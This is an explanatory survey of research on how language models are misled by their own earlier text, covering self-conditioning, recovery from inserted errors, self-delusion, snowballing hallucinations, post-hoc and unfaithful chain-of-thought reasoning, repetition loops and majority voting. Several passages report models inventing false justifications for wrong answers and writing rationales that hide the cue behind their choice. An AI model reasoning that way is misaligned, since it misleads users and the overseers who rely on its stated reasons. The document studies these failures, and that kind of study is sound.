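A model's earlier reply can cause errors in a later one. In one conversation, a user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and later wrote "use t-SNE instead", naming another such method. With the UMAP code still in the context, the model carried over its Jaccard metric setting, which caused a bug. The model wrote correct t-SNE code when the earlier reply was removed.

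To estimate how common such cases are, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label 729 replies by GPT-5.2. It flagged 104 of them (14.3%), most often because GPT-5.2 had stuck to an earlier reply instead of following the user's new instruction. Others reused wrong code or repeated an invented fact. These three groups contained 96 of the flagged replies. When the researchers replaced the earlier assistant replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated new answers, all 96 problems disappeared.

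They conclude that the content of the replies, not their length, causes the problem. That is probably right, but the test could hardly have come out otherwise, since a model can't carry over an error from a reply it doesn't see. A second attempt with the original history would have been a useful control, because some of the 96 problems might have disappeared then too.

In *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026), a model summarizes each stretch of its reasoning and continues from the summary, which keeps its context short enough for it to work reliably. But a summary could preserve a wrong conclusion and drop the working that would have exposed the error.

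### Recovering from an inserted error

The formula for H assumes that errors are never corrected, but models sometimes stop and correct themselves. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model inserted an error, such as changing 1.5 to 15, and the original model continued from the altered text. The table shows how often each model then reached the right answer on school maths (GSM8K) and competition maths (MATH-500).

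| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error inserted | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
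| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

On GSM8K, the three models with fewer than 30 billion parameters lost an average of 78.1 percentage points. Silver and colleagues report an average loss of 41.7 points for the larger models other than R1, but their GSM8K results average 45.1. The 41.7 figure matches the results on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of the test. If QwQ, a reasoning model, is also excluded, the larger models' average loss on GSM8K is 53.3 points. R1, the other reasoning model, lost only 7.1 points.

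QwQ recovered well from inserted errors only when the opening text was in its own style. On GSM8K, its accuracy after an error was 66.4% with such an opening and 24.0% when another model had written the opening. R1 did almost equally well with either kind of opening.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a similar experiment on the same school maths questions and got a very different result. They changed a single number or operator in one step of each solution that Gemma 2 9B had got right, then had the model continue. Only 3.9% of the continuations ended in a wrong answer, whereas the larger Gemma 2 27B had failed on most questions in the earlier test. The model could perhaps ignore these changes more easily than the errors that Silver and colleagues used. Recovery rates therefore depend heavily on the kind of error, so a model's rate on one kind is a poor guide to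 its rate on others.

Inserted errors also led to wrong answers more often on harder tasks. For Gemma-2-9B, the rate was 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The kind of change differed between the tests, but when Jia and Mu changed numbers in a harder arithmetic task as well, the rate was 64.5%. A likely reason is that the model can solve an easy question without relying on the written step. If so, much of what looks like recovery may involve no correction. A small model distilled from R1 passed on far fewer errors.

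Inserted errors are probably easier to catch than natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found this in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, when they tried to teach three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to correct themselves. They added artificial errors to a fifth of the training solutions and followed each error with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. On multiplication, accuracy rose by less than five points. On small Sudoku puzzles, two models gained about ten points and the third gained nothing.

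The trained models learned to recognise the artificial errors. But when Wu and colleagues tested them on errors made by an ordinary version of the same model, Qwen's recognition rate on Sudoku fell from 94% to 8%. On multiplication, Qwen still recognised 78% of the natural errors but corrected only 40%, and it often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

The artificial errors were not unrealistic: for multiplication, the program that made them could reproduce at least 95% of the natural errors exactly. The difference is probably in where the errors occur. The program puts them in random steps, which the model can usually do correctly, but natural errors occur in steps where the model's own calculation goes wrong, so recalculating tends to give the same wrong result.

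Nam and colleagues had more success with artificial errors, but their goal was to train models to answer correctly despite wrong replies in the context. They used reinforcement learning. With three wrong earlier replies in the context, Gemma-2-2B scored 62.8% on social reasoning questions, compared with 24.8% after the same training without the errors. Qwen3-4B gained nothing on logic questions. The training also didn't reliably help models improve over several attempts of their own. Learning to ignore a planted wrong answer to a question the model can solve doesn't teach it to solve questions it gets wrong.

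Pointing out the error doesn't always help either. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four open models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4, solved fewer than 40% of problems even when they were told where the error was. The paper attributes the models' failures mainly to not noticing errors, but this low rate suggests that they also have trouble correcting them.

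### Agents that see their own failures

An agent often learns of a mistake from a tool's error message or a failed test, but small models don't always use this information well. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B made errors in 79% of its runs on one set of tool-use tasks and 96% on another, and later repaired only 18.7% of the faulty steps. By the formula for H, repairs at that rate would lengthen the tasks the model can handle by less than a quarter.

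*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 727 agent runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of the runs where they recovered from every error, 20.6% where they recovered from none, and 18.0% where they recovered from only some. The rate for partial recovery may be low because those runs were harder from the start, since a run needs at least two errors to fall into that group. Agents that had recovered from one error were better at recovering from later errors of the same type.

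*The Cost of Failure* (2026) restarts agents from the same state, with the same number of actions left but different histories, to separate the effect of earlier errors from that of task difficulty. In its wider evaluations, errors are associated with lower success, including in advanced closed models.

A record of earlier failures in the context can also help the newest models. *LEAF* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and other models as robot controllers, and compared new attempts with and without such a record. In 20% of the cases with a single cause of failure, the agents succeeded only with the record, and in 1% they succeeded only without it. GPT-6 Astra kept hold of an object on just 40% of its first grasps, but it fixed its own slips within an attempt twice as often as Opus and matched Opus overall.

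This is consistent with the running-sum experiment, because a dropped object is visible evidence of failure, whereas nothing in the edited histories marked a total as wrong. As robot controllers, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 also recovered more often when they received an outside measurement of how far off they had been, and they could usually carry out the repair once they knew the hidden cause.

The agents had more trouble with their own records of completed steps. When they accidentally undid a step, they rarely restored it. Once they had marked a subgoal as done in their plan, they kept working on the remaining objects and seldom checked it again.

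## Circular reasoning: when a model takes its own output as evidence

An agent reasons circularly when it marks a subgoal as done and never checks it again, because it treats its own note as outside evidence. People also use the term "circular reasoning" when a model settles on an answer and then writes reasons to fit it, and when a model repeats the same sentences or digits until it reaches its length limit. These faults can occur together or separately. For example, a model can invent reasons without becoming more confident in its answer, and it can repeat digits without making any claim.

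### Self-delusion

Self-delusion occurs when a model wrongly updates its beliefs about the world based on text or actions it produced. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with a game. A prize is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and the other box holds a frog. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model learns from records of many such games. The records show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

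From these records, the model correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and that a prize always follows. If the expert opens box 1, the model can safely infer that the prize is there.

Now the model plays the game itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. The choice enters its context in the same form as an expert's choice would, and the model updates on it by Bayes' rule. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the chosen box, then

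P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The model is now certain that it will get the prize. It would have been just as certain if it had picked box 2.

The error lies in the 1 and the 0 that multiply the halves, because they describe how the expert chooses. The model picked without knowing θ, so it was equally likely to pick box 1 wherever the prize was. Ortega and colleagues write do(a) for an action that the model takes itself. The notation comes from the theory of causation, where it marks an intervention, a value that someone sets from outside the usual process. The probability of the choice is then the same for both boxes and cancels out, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) = ½. The chance of a prize is

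P(prize | do(a)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½

The same thing happens with an imperfect expert. Suppose the expert is right 90% of the time, and the model names the same box twice before anyone opens one. If the model treats both choices as the expert's, the first raises its probability for that box from 0.5 to 0.9, and the second raises it to 0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) = 0.988, although the model has received no information about the boxes.

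| Belief that the chosen box holds the prize | Choice treated as the expert's (conditioning) | Choice treated as the model's own (intervention) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect expert, one choice | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90% expert, one choice | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 90% expert, two choices of the same box | 0.988 | 0.5 |

The second choice will probably match the first, because the model draws it from its updated beliefs. The chance of a match is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, compared with 0.5 if the model made no inference from its first choice. If it keeps choosing, it becomes nearly certain of one box, but that box holds the frog in only half of all runs.

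Feedback from the world doesn't always correct the error. Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, where the best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide by three the odds that machine 3 is the best, relative to any other machine. But a model that mistakes its own choice for the expert's also multiplies those odds by six, so the probability it assigns to machine 3 being the best rises from 20% to 33%, when it should fall to about 8%.

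In one simulated run, the model played the same wrong machine in 19 of 20 rounds and won only five times. Two of the three runs with this error settled on a wrong machine. In all three runs where the model treated its choices as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine.

### When a model can safely condition on its own text

Conditioning a model on its own choices is harmless if no hidden cause influenced the expert's choices. If the context shows where the prize is, the choice adds no information, so conditioning and intervention give the same result. The error is also small when the context includes most of what the expert knew.

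Sometimes a model can rely on its own output because writing it makes it true. If the host of the game puts the prize in whichever box the model names, the model should be certain that the prize is there. Similarly, a model making up a story can name its heroine Anna and rely on that from then on.

For a language model, the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and the hidden cause is whatever they knew when they wrote it. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name a paper's author have usually seen the paper, so a name in the training text is good evidence of who wrote it. Once the model's guess is in the context, the model may treat it as a fact and build on it, even though the guess isn't good evidence.

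A model can take its own guess as evidence even in maths, where the question determines the answer and an ideal reasoner needs no private information. A model that can't work out a step with the computation available to it is in much the same position as the player with the boxes, because the result is hidden from it. It learned from solutions written by people who knew the result, so its guess can look like the work of someone who had done the calculation.

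The theory doesn't show how often real models make this mistake, because they may learn to treat their own text differently. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a test that comes close to measuring this. The experimenters stopped a model partway through its reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence in the model's voice, with an announcement of a double-check and the model's second choice given as the correct move. The grid hadn't changed, and the sentence included no reason for the switch.

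The model switched to the named move every time when it had been less than 70% likely, at that point, to make the move from its original run, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or more. Control sentences showed that the effect came mainly from the content, not just the extra text. The inserted sentence describes a look at the grid that never happened, much as the choice of a box implied knowledge the model never had. However, the experimenters required a move immediately after the sentence, so the model could not check the claim in writing.

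### Training on the model's own games

Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching. During training, the model makes its own choice, and an expert then reveals the right one. The expert must know the hidden facts and be available throughout training. Records of old games aren't enough, because they can't show what would have happened if the model had chosen differently from the expert.

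Douglas and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no expert. They built a game in which a player opens a padlock by setting 15 switches to match a secret code. The first ten settings were the same in every game, and the last five were random. They trained a small transformer on games played by experts who knew the whole code and never flipped a switch wrongly. When the model played, it had to guess the last five settings, but it predicted that the lock would open as it had for the experts.

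The researchers then had the model play, labelled its unsuccessful games as failures, and trained it on the results. This mostly corrected what the model expected from its guesses. The delusion, measured as the gap between the model's prediction that the lock would open and the truth, fell from 1.3863 to 0.1773. The model's success rate at finding the code hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%.

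Douglas and colleagues suggest that chat and reasoning models should suffer less from self-delusion than models trained only to predict text, because developers train them extensively on their own output. However, they tested this idea only on small models that played simple games. It would fit the finding that Qwen3's thinking mode removed self-conditioning, although the deletion of old reasoning could also explain that finding.

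### The gauge that confirms itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel describes a related mistake in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000). A driver, Roxanne, trusts her fuel gauge without ever having checked it. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "full" when the tank was full, so it was right this time. After many such observations, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

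Roxanne's gauge would pass this test every time, even if its needle were stuck on "full". The probability of agreement is 1 whether or not the gauge works, so agreement shouldn't change her opinion of the gauge.

Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that a true belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge happens to work, each of Roxanne's steps seems to meet that standard, so the theory seems to imply that she can know the gauge is reliable without having tested it.

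Roxanne's mistake differs from that of the model with the boxes. The model's random choice had no connection with the prize, whereas her gauge may well be connected to the tank. If it is, each reading is evidence about the fuel, and she goes wrong only when she counts the readings as evidence about the gauge.

A model may check a date it has recalled by recalling it again. If the memory is wrong, it will probably be wrong both times. A check is useful only to the extent that a false answer is more likely to fail it than a true one. Redoing a multiplication by a different method can meet that condition, but rereading the first result and agreeing with it does not.

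Seeing its earlier answer can make a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their answers in 17.2% of cases when their first answer was visible and in 33.2% when it was hidden. The visible answer held no new information about the question. Some of the gap may be harmless random variation, because a model that can't see its first answer may give a different one even if the advice doesn't influence it.

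### Whether models prefer their own text to other sources

A model that takes its own text as evidence might also favour it over text from other sources. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) reports an early test with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models. Each model answered questions after being given two passages, one it had written and one from Wikipedia. The passages supported different answers, only one of which was right.

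When the model's own passage had the right answer, GPT-4 answered 91% of questions correctly on one question set and 95% on the other. When only the Wikipedia passage had it, GPT-4 answered 18% and 19% correctly, even though it had answered all of those questions correctly when it saw the Wikipedia passage alone.

The models' preference for their own passages was about as strong on questions where the passage contradicted the answer the model had given without any passage, so a match with what the model had learned in training doesn't fully explain it. The models also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly.

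The experiments point to two other causes. Generated passages were worded more like the question, and they were complete, while the Wikipedia extracts broke off after about 100 words. On the experimenters' scale, 0 means no preference and 1 means that the model always follows the generated passage. On one question set, GPT-3.5 scored 0.75 with complete passages and 0.48 when the experimenters cut its passages off like the Wikipedia extracts. For the larger Llama model, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.22. Much of the preference was therefore for these features of the text, regardless of who wrote it.

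Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B paraphrase human-written texts to make the passages more alike. Both models rated their own versions higher for general quality. When rating how well each passage answered a question, GPT-3.5 showed no significant preference for its own, but Llama still did. When the models had to answer from a pair of passages, they showed no overall preference for self-written text, and the factual accuracy of the passages mattered more. They still favoured passages whose wording closely matched the question.

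In another test, *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (2026) had a Phi model and a Llama model rate how much sense sentences made in contexts that one of the two had written. Neither model showed much bias towards its own contexts. Both gave the sentences that made the most sense higher scores in the other model's contexts, though there were few such sentences.

These later results suggest that the early finding was mostly due to relevance and completeness. The finding still matters to anyone who combines self-written text with search results, because a model writes its own passage for the question at hand, so the passage tends to be relevant and complete. None of the three tests used a current frontier model.

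### Defending an answer that is already on the page

A model that answers before explaining writes its reasons with that answer already in its context. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when the answer is wrong. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT (which then ran on GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. Each question was about whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, or whether a series of flights connects two cities.

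These questions take several steps to work out, but the models began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time. ChatGPT answered 39.9% of them correctly, and GPT-4 answered 16.6% correctly. They justified every wrong answer. For example, GPT-4 stated that 10,733 isn't prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but 3 × 3,577 is 10,731.

Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false claim in a new conversation. When they asked whether 10,733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly answered "no". Overall, ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as wrong, and GPT-4 identified 87% of its own. The models could therefore recognise most of these claims as false but made them anyway after giving a wrong answer, which Zhang and colleagues call snowballing.

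A general tendency to answer "no" would have inflated these figures, since every claim in the second conversation was false. But it can't fully explain them, because the models often answered "yes" to the original questions about senators and flights, where the correct answer was always "no".

Self-delusion may explain the invented factors. Someone who writes that a number isn't prime has usually found a factor, so a factor is the natural thing to write next. Or the model may just be keeping its text consistent, since people rarely contradict themselves in the next sentence. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

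The models did much better when Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the questions. Their error rate fell to zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the prime number questions and at most 30% on the flight questions. But about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a false claim that it could recognise as false when shown the claim separately. A mistake in an early step could lead to further false claims, just as a wrong first word could.

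### After-the-fact reasons in reasoning models

A reasoning model may lean towards an answer before it has written anything, even though it writes its rationale first and no visible answer can bias that rationale from the start. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that comes after the conclusion is established. The order of the text doesn't show whether the reasoning was post-hoc.

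In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models the same question in two directions. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash argued that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts, although the correct answer is "yes". In one of these attempts, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents.

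The study used 4,834 such pairs and ten answers to each question. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as after-the-fact reasoning if the model was much more accurate on one question than on the other and its errors matched a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that type of question. The rate was 13.5% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The rate rose slightly when Claude had room for a much longer rationale. It then invented reasons for answering some questions that it had declined to answer under the shorter limit for lack of information.

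The cause remains uncertain. Changing the word order may also change which facts a model recalls, and different facts can legitimately lead to different answers. Arcuschin and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the main explanation, partly because they could detect some of the leaning in the models' internal states before the reasoning began.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) studied those early states in more detail in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict the answer from a model's internal state, on small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models just before the models wrote their rationales. Each probe's score was how often it ranked a "yes" case above a "no" case, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.81 and 1.00 on questions about history, social behaviour and sport, but between 0.69 and 0.88 on logic.

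Some of the models also gained the most from the rationale on logic questions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on these rose from 65.4% without a rationale to 89.6% with one. The model seems to have worked out many of these answers while writing the rationale, whereas on the other questions it often had an answer from the start.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found similar early signals in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, when the models had to decide whether to call a software tool. Probes predicted the decision with scores above 0.9 before the first word of reasoning, and these predictions agreed with those at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

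A probe may only pick up features of the question that make one answer likely, so its prediction doesn't prove that the model has decided. Both studies therefore changed the internal states to push the models towards the other answer. In Esakkiraja and colleagues' strongest tests, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the reasoning models' decisions. For example, when a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", the model had a volume control but no music player, and it normally explained that it couldn't play the song. After the push, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

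Cox and colleagues saw models invent facts under such pressure, including that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the models stated true facts but drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These experiments show that a model can write reasons for an answer imposed on it from outside. Because the researchers kept pushing while the models wrote, the results don't show that a model's own early leaning is strong enough to have the same effect. The researchers also tested a reasoning model, which rarely changed its answer when pushed.

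A model that leans toward an answer early can still be swayed by its own text. When Cox and colleagues replaced the rationale with dots, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of 20 combinations of model and question type. When they replaced it with a misleading rationale, every model changed more than half of its answers on the history questions, even though the models didn't need the rationale to answer those.

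In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) studied questions that contained a cue favouring one option. Models sometimes chose that option and wrote a rationale that didn't mention the cue. Probes could predict this before the model had written anything, as well as another language model could detect it from the whole rationale. Probes run after the rationale did better still.

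#### Where in the rationale the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tested when gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B settle on an answer by cutting off the rationale after each sentence and asking for an answer at once. They left out cases where the model was already right without reasoning. In most of the rest, confidence in the final answer jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. This happened after 13–23% of the rationale for Gemma and 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. The text that followed often included phrases of doubt and rechecking, but it hardly affected the answer.

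The model's answer depended on the text before the jump. When the researchers changed 20% of the numbers in that text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed the same share of numbers after the jump. Part of that difference is expected, because the model could still read the original working when only the later text was changed.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little or no influence on the answer. But the later checks may still be sound, because a sound check of a right answer leaves it unchanged. If a late check had overturned the answer, the jump to the final answer would usually have come at that check, so the method would have counted the check as part of the useful reasoning. To find out whether the checks work, an experimenter would have to insert an error before the jump and let the model continue to the end.

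Researchers sometimes treat reasoning as post-hoc if the model gives the same answer with and without it. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), such agreement occurs mostly on questions where the model has a strong initial belief, while unfaithful reasoning is more common where that belief is weak. A model with a strong initial belief may still write a good explanation of its answer, so agreement alone is weak evidence that the reasoning is post-hoc.

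A later explanation can also describe a decision that the model never made. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a guessing game in which a model is supposed to have a number in mind. When the user asks, after several questions, which number it chose, the model produces one that fits the conversation. That reply doesn't show that the model had any number in mind earlier. The same applies when someone asks a model why it gave an answer, since the explanation comes from a new computation that already has the answer in its input.

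### Text that repeats itself

Language models have produced repetitive text since their early days. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), the problem became less severe as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models. The training examples for reasoning models contain a lot of backtracking and second thoughts, which are somewhat repetitive.

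*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 tasks likely to cause such loops. They include square roots to hundreds of digits, long division, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes, and the instructions require the model to write out every step. A numerical loop repeats digits, and a statement loop repeats sentences. Repeated digits can be correct, as in the decimal expansion of 1/7, 0.142857142857... The arithmetic tasks therefore require at most 500 digits, so that long calculations can be told apart from endless ones.

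The table shows how often some of the models looped.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% |

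Numerical loops affected both ordinary and reasoning models. Statement loops were common mainly in reasoning models, especially those distilled from R1. Qwen3-32B also reasons at length but had far fewer, so long rationales don't always lead to statement loops. These rates are a poor guide to how often models loop in everyday use. On AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, no model looped more than 10% of the time, and Gemini and Claude never did.

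#### How loops start and why they continue

A statement loop usually starts when the model can't solve the problem but keeps writing. It writes more and more sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait" and retries the same ideas in different words. Duan and colleagues grouped sentences by the model's internal state and found that the model was already cycling through the same few groups before it repeated any sentence word for word. A numerical loop starts when a calculation produces a long run of similar digits, such as zeros in a square root, which soon fill the recent part of the context.

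Duan and colleagues attribute the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token affects the next one. The models they examined gave most of their attention to the beginning of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once the recent text is repetitive, the same tokens become more likely to come next, and each repetition adds more of the same text, until the next token is almost certain.

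That certainty matters because a sentence repeats exactly only if every token in it does. Suppose a repeated sentence has 20 tokens. If the model repeats each token with probability 0.9, the chance that it repeats the whole sentence is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With a probability of 0.999 per token, the chance is about 98%, and the sentence will repeat about 50 times on average before anything changes. More random sampling makes loops less frequent, but numerical loops persisted even at a high randomness setting.

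The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. Repeated tokens would receive a larger share of attention because there are more of them, even if something else kept the loop going. A stronger test would reduce the attention to the repeated text and check whether the model stops looping. The detailed analysis also focused on two models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B.

Duan and colleagues describe a loop as text that acts as a logical premise for its own repetition. This description fits some statement loops, in which each failure to find an answer becomes the model's reason for another attempt, but not a string of zeros, which supports no conclusion.

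A model's internal states change before its words start to repeat, so a monitor can sometimes give a warning. One monitor used a classifier trained to recognise loop-like states and raised an alarm when the classifier's scores stayed high over several sentences. Across eight models, it caught 64–76% of statement loops, on average about 37 to 51 sentences before the repetition began. It also raised false alarms in 24–34% of normal runs.

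The false alarms would be a serious problem in use, because loops are much rarer in ordinary work than in the balanced test. Suppose 5% of runs end in a statement loop, and the monitor catches 75% of them with a false-alarm rate of 30%. In 1,000 runs, it would flag about 38 loops and 285 normal runs. A system that stopped every flagged run would stop between seven and eight normal runs for each loop it prevented.

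## What agreement among a model's own answers shows

A loop repeats text within a single run. Models also repeat themselves across separate runs, and people often take that kind of repetition as a sign that the answer is right. Self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, is the standard way to use it:

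1. A system asks one model the same question several times, with some randomness, so that the model writes a different rationale each time.
2. It discards the rationales and keeps the final answers.
3. It returns the most common answer.

The model generates each run without the others in its context, so a mistake in one rationale can't spread to the rest, as it can in a long conversation. With 40 runs per question, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM 540B and from 60.1% to 78.0% for a GPT-3 model. The lower figures come from a single rationale per question, in which the model always chose the most likely next token.

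### An estimate of the sum over rationales

The chance that a model ends up at answer y is a sum over every rationale it might write, and a single run is one draw from that sum. If a system draws m rationales, it can estimate the whole sum by counting:

P(y | x) ≈ (number of runs that end in y) / m

The typical error of this estimate is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true probability. For p = 0.6, that is about 15 percentage points with 10 runs and 5 with 100. The vote then picks the answer with the largest estimated share.

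Voting over many answers removes the luck of drawing only one. In the earlier example with invented hints, a model that wrote one hint was right 69% of the time, and most of its mistakes came from bad hints. If that rate held on every question, and each question had two possible answers, a majority vote over enough answers would almost always be right.

The most common answer doesn't have to come from the most likely text. Suppose one rationale with a probability of 10% leads to answer A, and thirty rationales with a probability of 1% each lead to answer B. A search for the most likely text finds A, but B has three times as much probability in total. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) introduces a sampling method that favours answers like B. It did better on maths and coding tests than a method that favours complete texts with a high probability.

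Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each sampled answer by the probability the model gave its rationale. PaLM scored 74.1% on GSM8K with these weights, adjusted for length, and 74.4% when every answer counted equally. The weights didn't help because the model gave right and wrong solutions nearly the same probability.

### Neither logic nor testimony

Self-consistency compares a model's answers to the same question, so it doesn't test logical consistency, which is whether different statements can be true together. In the earlier example of the Indian river and the Argentine salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually answered "no" whichever way round the question was asked. A vote would return "no" for both versions, and one of those answers has to be wrong.

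Agreement among samples also differs from agreement among independent witnesses. If two strangers separately report that a red car ran the light, it probably did, because each saw the junction for themselves. Two samples from one model share the question and the weights, so an error in the weights will turn up in most of the samples. Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of which answer the model tends to give, without adding evidence that the answer is true.

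An outside observer can still learn from agreement. It shows what the model tends to say, which the observer didn't know, and models are generally right more often on questions where they strongly favour one answer. Only experiments can show how much more often.

### The jury argument

The usual case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about juries in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each voter is independently right with probability p. The chance that a majority of n voters is right, for odd n, is

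Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

If p is 0.6, a jury of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and the figure approaches 100% as the jury grows.

This doesn't apply to every model that gets 60% of a test right, because 60% is an average over questions. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half. Its single answers are still right 60% of the time overall, but voting gives a very different result than it would if the model had a 60% chance of being right on every question.

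| Votes | Right 60% of the time on every question | Easy half (80%) | Hard half (40%) | Average of the two halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 68% | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| 11 | 75% | 99% | 25% | 62% |
| 101 | 98% | 100% | 2% | 51% |

Repeated answers to any one question are independent, as Condorcet's theorem requires. But on the hard half of the questions, the model's most common answer is wrong, and voting selects it more reliably as more answers are added. Accuracy over the whole test therefore tends to 50%, which is worse than asking once. Across the whole test, two answers to the same question have a correlation of only 1/6, but that is enough to prevent voting from improving accuracy.

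Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, derived the best number of votes for such a mixture. If a share α of the questions is easy, with accuracy p₁ on those and p₂ on the hard ones, it is roughly

K = 2 · ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

For the example, this gives 5.4, which fits the peak at five votes. The researchers saw the same rise and fall when GPT-3.5 answered school physics questions.

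Repeated sampling can correct errors that vary from run to run, but it can't help when the answer the model is most likely to give is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for questions with two answers. Let V be the probability that the majority answer among the samples differs from the answer the model is most likely to give. The majority is then wrong with probability V if that answer is right, and with probability 1 − V if it is wrong. V approaches zero in both cases as the number of samples grows, and without outside information there is generally no way to tell which case applies.

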